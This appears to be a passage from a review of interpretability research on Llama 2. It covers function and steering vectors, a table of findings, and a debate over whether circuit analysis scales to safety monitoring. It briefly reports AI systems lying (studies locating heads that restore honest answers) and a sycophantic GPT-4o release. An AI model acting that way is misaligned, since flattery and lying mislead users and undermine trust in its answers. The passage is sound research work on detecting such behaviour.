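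### Chat tuning and open conversation

Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked better on average in tuned models than in base models, especially when the vectors included many heads or the base model had responded poorly. Task vectors worked worse after tuning, so whether a representation still works in a tuned model may depend on the method used to extract and insert it. The researchers suggest that tuning might spread access to task information over more heads, but the results varied widely between models.

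Testing on short prompts leaves a larger gap in the evidence. Todd and colleagues put words into ordinary sentences, such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", and added the antonym vector. GPT-J gave the antonym 67.7% of the time, up from 0.3% without the vector. This shows that the vector works without a list of examples in the prompt, but the model only had to produce one particular word within five tokens. In a conversation, the task can change from one turn to the next, and the model's own earlier answers become part of its input. Truth probes trained on single statements did very poorly when other researchers tested them on longer conversations.

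The table lists the main Llama 2 findings and the models and inputs behind them.

| Finding and study | Llama 2 version | Input | Evidence from other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes read places and dates; Gurnee and Tegmark | 7B, 13B, 70B base | Names and headlines | Later work on the 7B found curves for dates, not just one line |
| A direction separates true from false; Marks and Tegmark | 7B, 13B, 70B base | Single statements | Bürger and colleagues found a two-dimensional version in 13B chat and Llama 3 8B |
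| English words appear in middle layers; Wendler and colleagues | 7B, 13B, 70B base | One-word answers | Zhong and colleagues saw it in the 13B, but not in every model with other training data |
| Languages share concepts; Dumas and colleagues | 7B, 70B base | One-word translations | Körner and colleagues found similar results in EuroLLM 1.7B |
| About 400 heads can solve logic puzzles; Dutta and colleagues | 7B base | Puzzles with solved examples | None known |
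| The model recalls a linking fact silently; Yang and colleagues | 7B, 13B, 70B base | Single sentences | Biran and colleagues found stages in the 7B and 13B; longer chains in other models broke the order |
| A few enormous activations are essential; Sun and colleagues | 7B, 13B, 70B base | Varied text | Other studies traced their source in the 7B and found them in newer models |
| One head is active on code and idle on Wikipedia; Guo and colleagues | 7B base | Code and articles | Ferrando and Voita may have found the same head |
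| A few heads carry a task; Todd and colleagues | 7B, 13B, 70B base | Word pairs | Da Silva and colleagues found large differences between families |
| Adding a vector changes behaviour; Panickssery and colleagues | 7B, 13B chat | Two-option questions, written answers | Tan and colleagues found that steering can fail on individual inputs |
| 46 heads can restore honest answers; Campbell and colleagues | 70B chat | True-or-false questions | A study of 20 chat models reports similar concentration, but not a repeat of these heads |
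| About 35 components suppress a forbidden word; Wang and colleagues | 7B, 13B, 70B chat | One-word completions | None known |
| Some heads promote apologies; Chen and colleagues | 13B chat | One challenge to an answer | None known for these heads |

Most findings that cover all three sizes concern base models, while those about lying, forbidden words and apologies come only from chat models. Steering is the main exception, since Panickssery and colleagues extracted steering vectors from both base and chat models.

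### Can detailed circuit work scale?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay, that researchers should assume findings from small models won't hold in large ones. They compare large language models to the weather, which meteorologists study without following every molecule. A model's behaviour may likewise come from too many weak interactions for anyone to follow one by one. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind has to leave out almost everything, including the unusual cases where safety failures are likely to happen.

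They also point to the field's record, including the Chinchilla study, which they describe as months of work for an explanation that weakened when the task format changed slightly. This is partly fair, since Lieberum and colleagues call their own results noisy and at times contradictory, and say that manual circuit analysis takes a great deal of labour. However, changing the punctuation or removing the introduction made no significant difference. The explanation broke down when the labels changed, and when the new labels were numbers, the model itself did badly at the task.

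Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers this kind of argument without naming the essay. He points out that biologists haven't given up on studying living things, and that neural networks should be easier to study because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Current methods may be inadequate, but he sees that as a reason to look for better ones. He also cites cases where studying a network's internals led to better designs, such as work on induction heads that improved a different type of language model.

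Potts concedes more on safety, where he says he has no success story. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause or fix it. If he had to judge the risk of a deployed model, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the longer term.

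Hendrycks and Hiscott want to replace circuit analysis with top-down methods that study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to monitor or control a model. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream is more stable than individual heads, which gives this approach some support. But function vectors and steering vectors also act on the whole residual stream, and they fail in many models or on many inputs, so working at a higher level doesn't by itself make a finding general.

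The compression argument is strongest against the hope of explaining an entire model. A circuit study can make a much smaller claim, such as that certain heads convert a chosen option into its letter. Researchers can make and check that claim without summarising terabytes of weights. But even this claim held fully only for the labels A to D, so a safety monitor built on those heads could miss the same behaviour in a slightly different format. Automating the search for circuits would reduce the labour, but researchers would still have to find out which format changes break the explanation.
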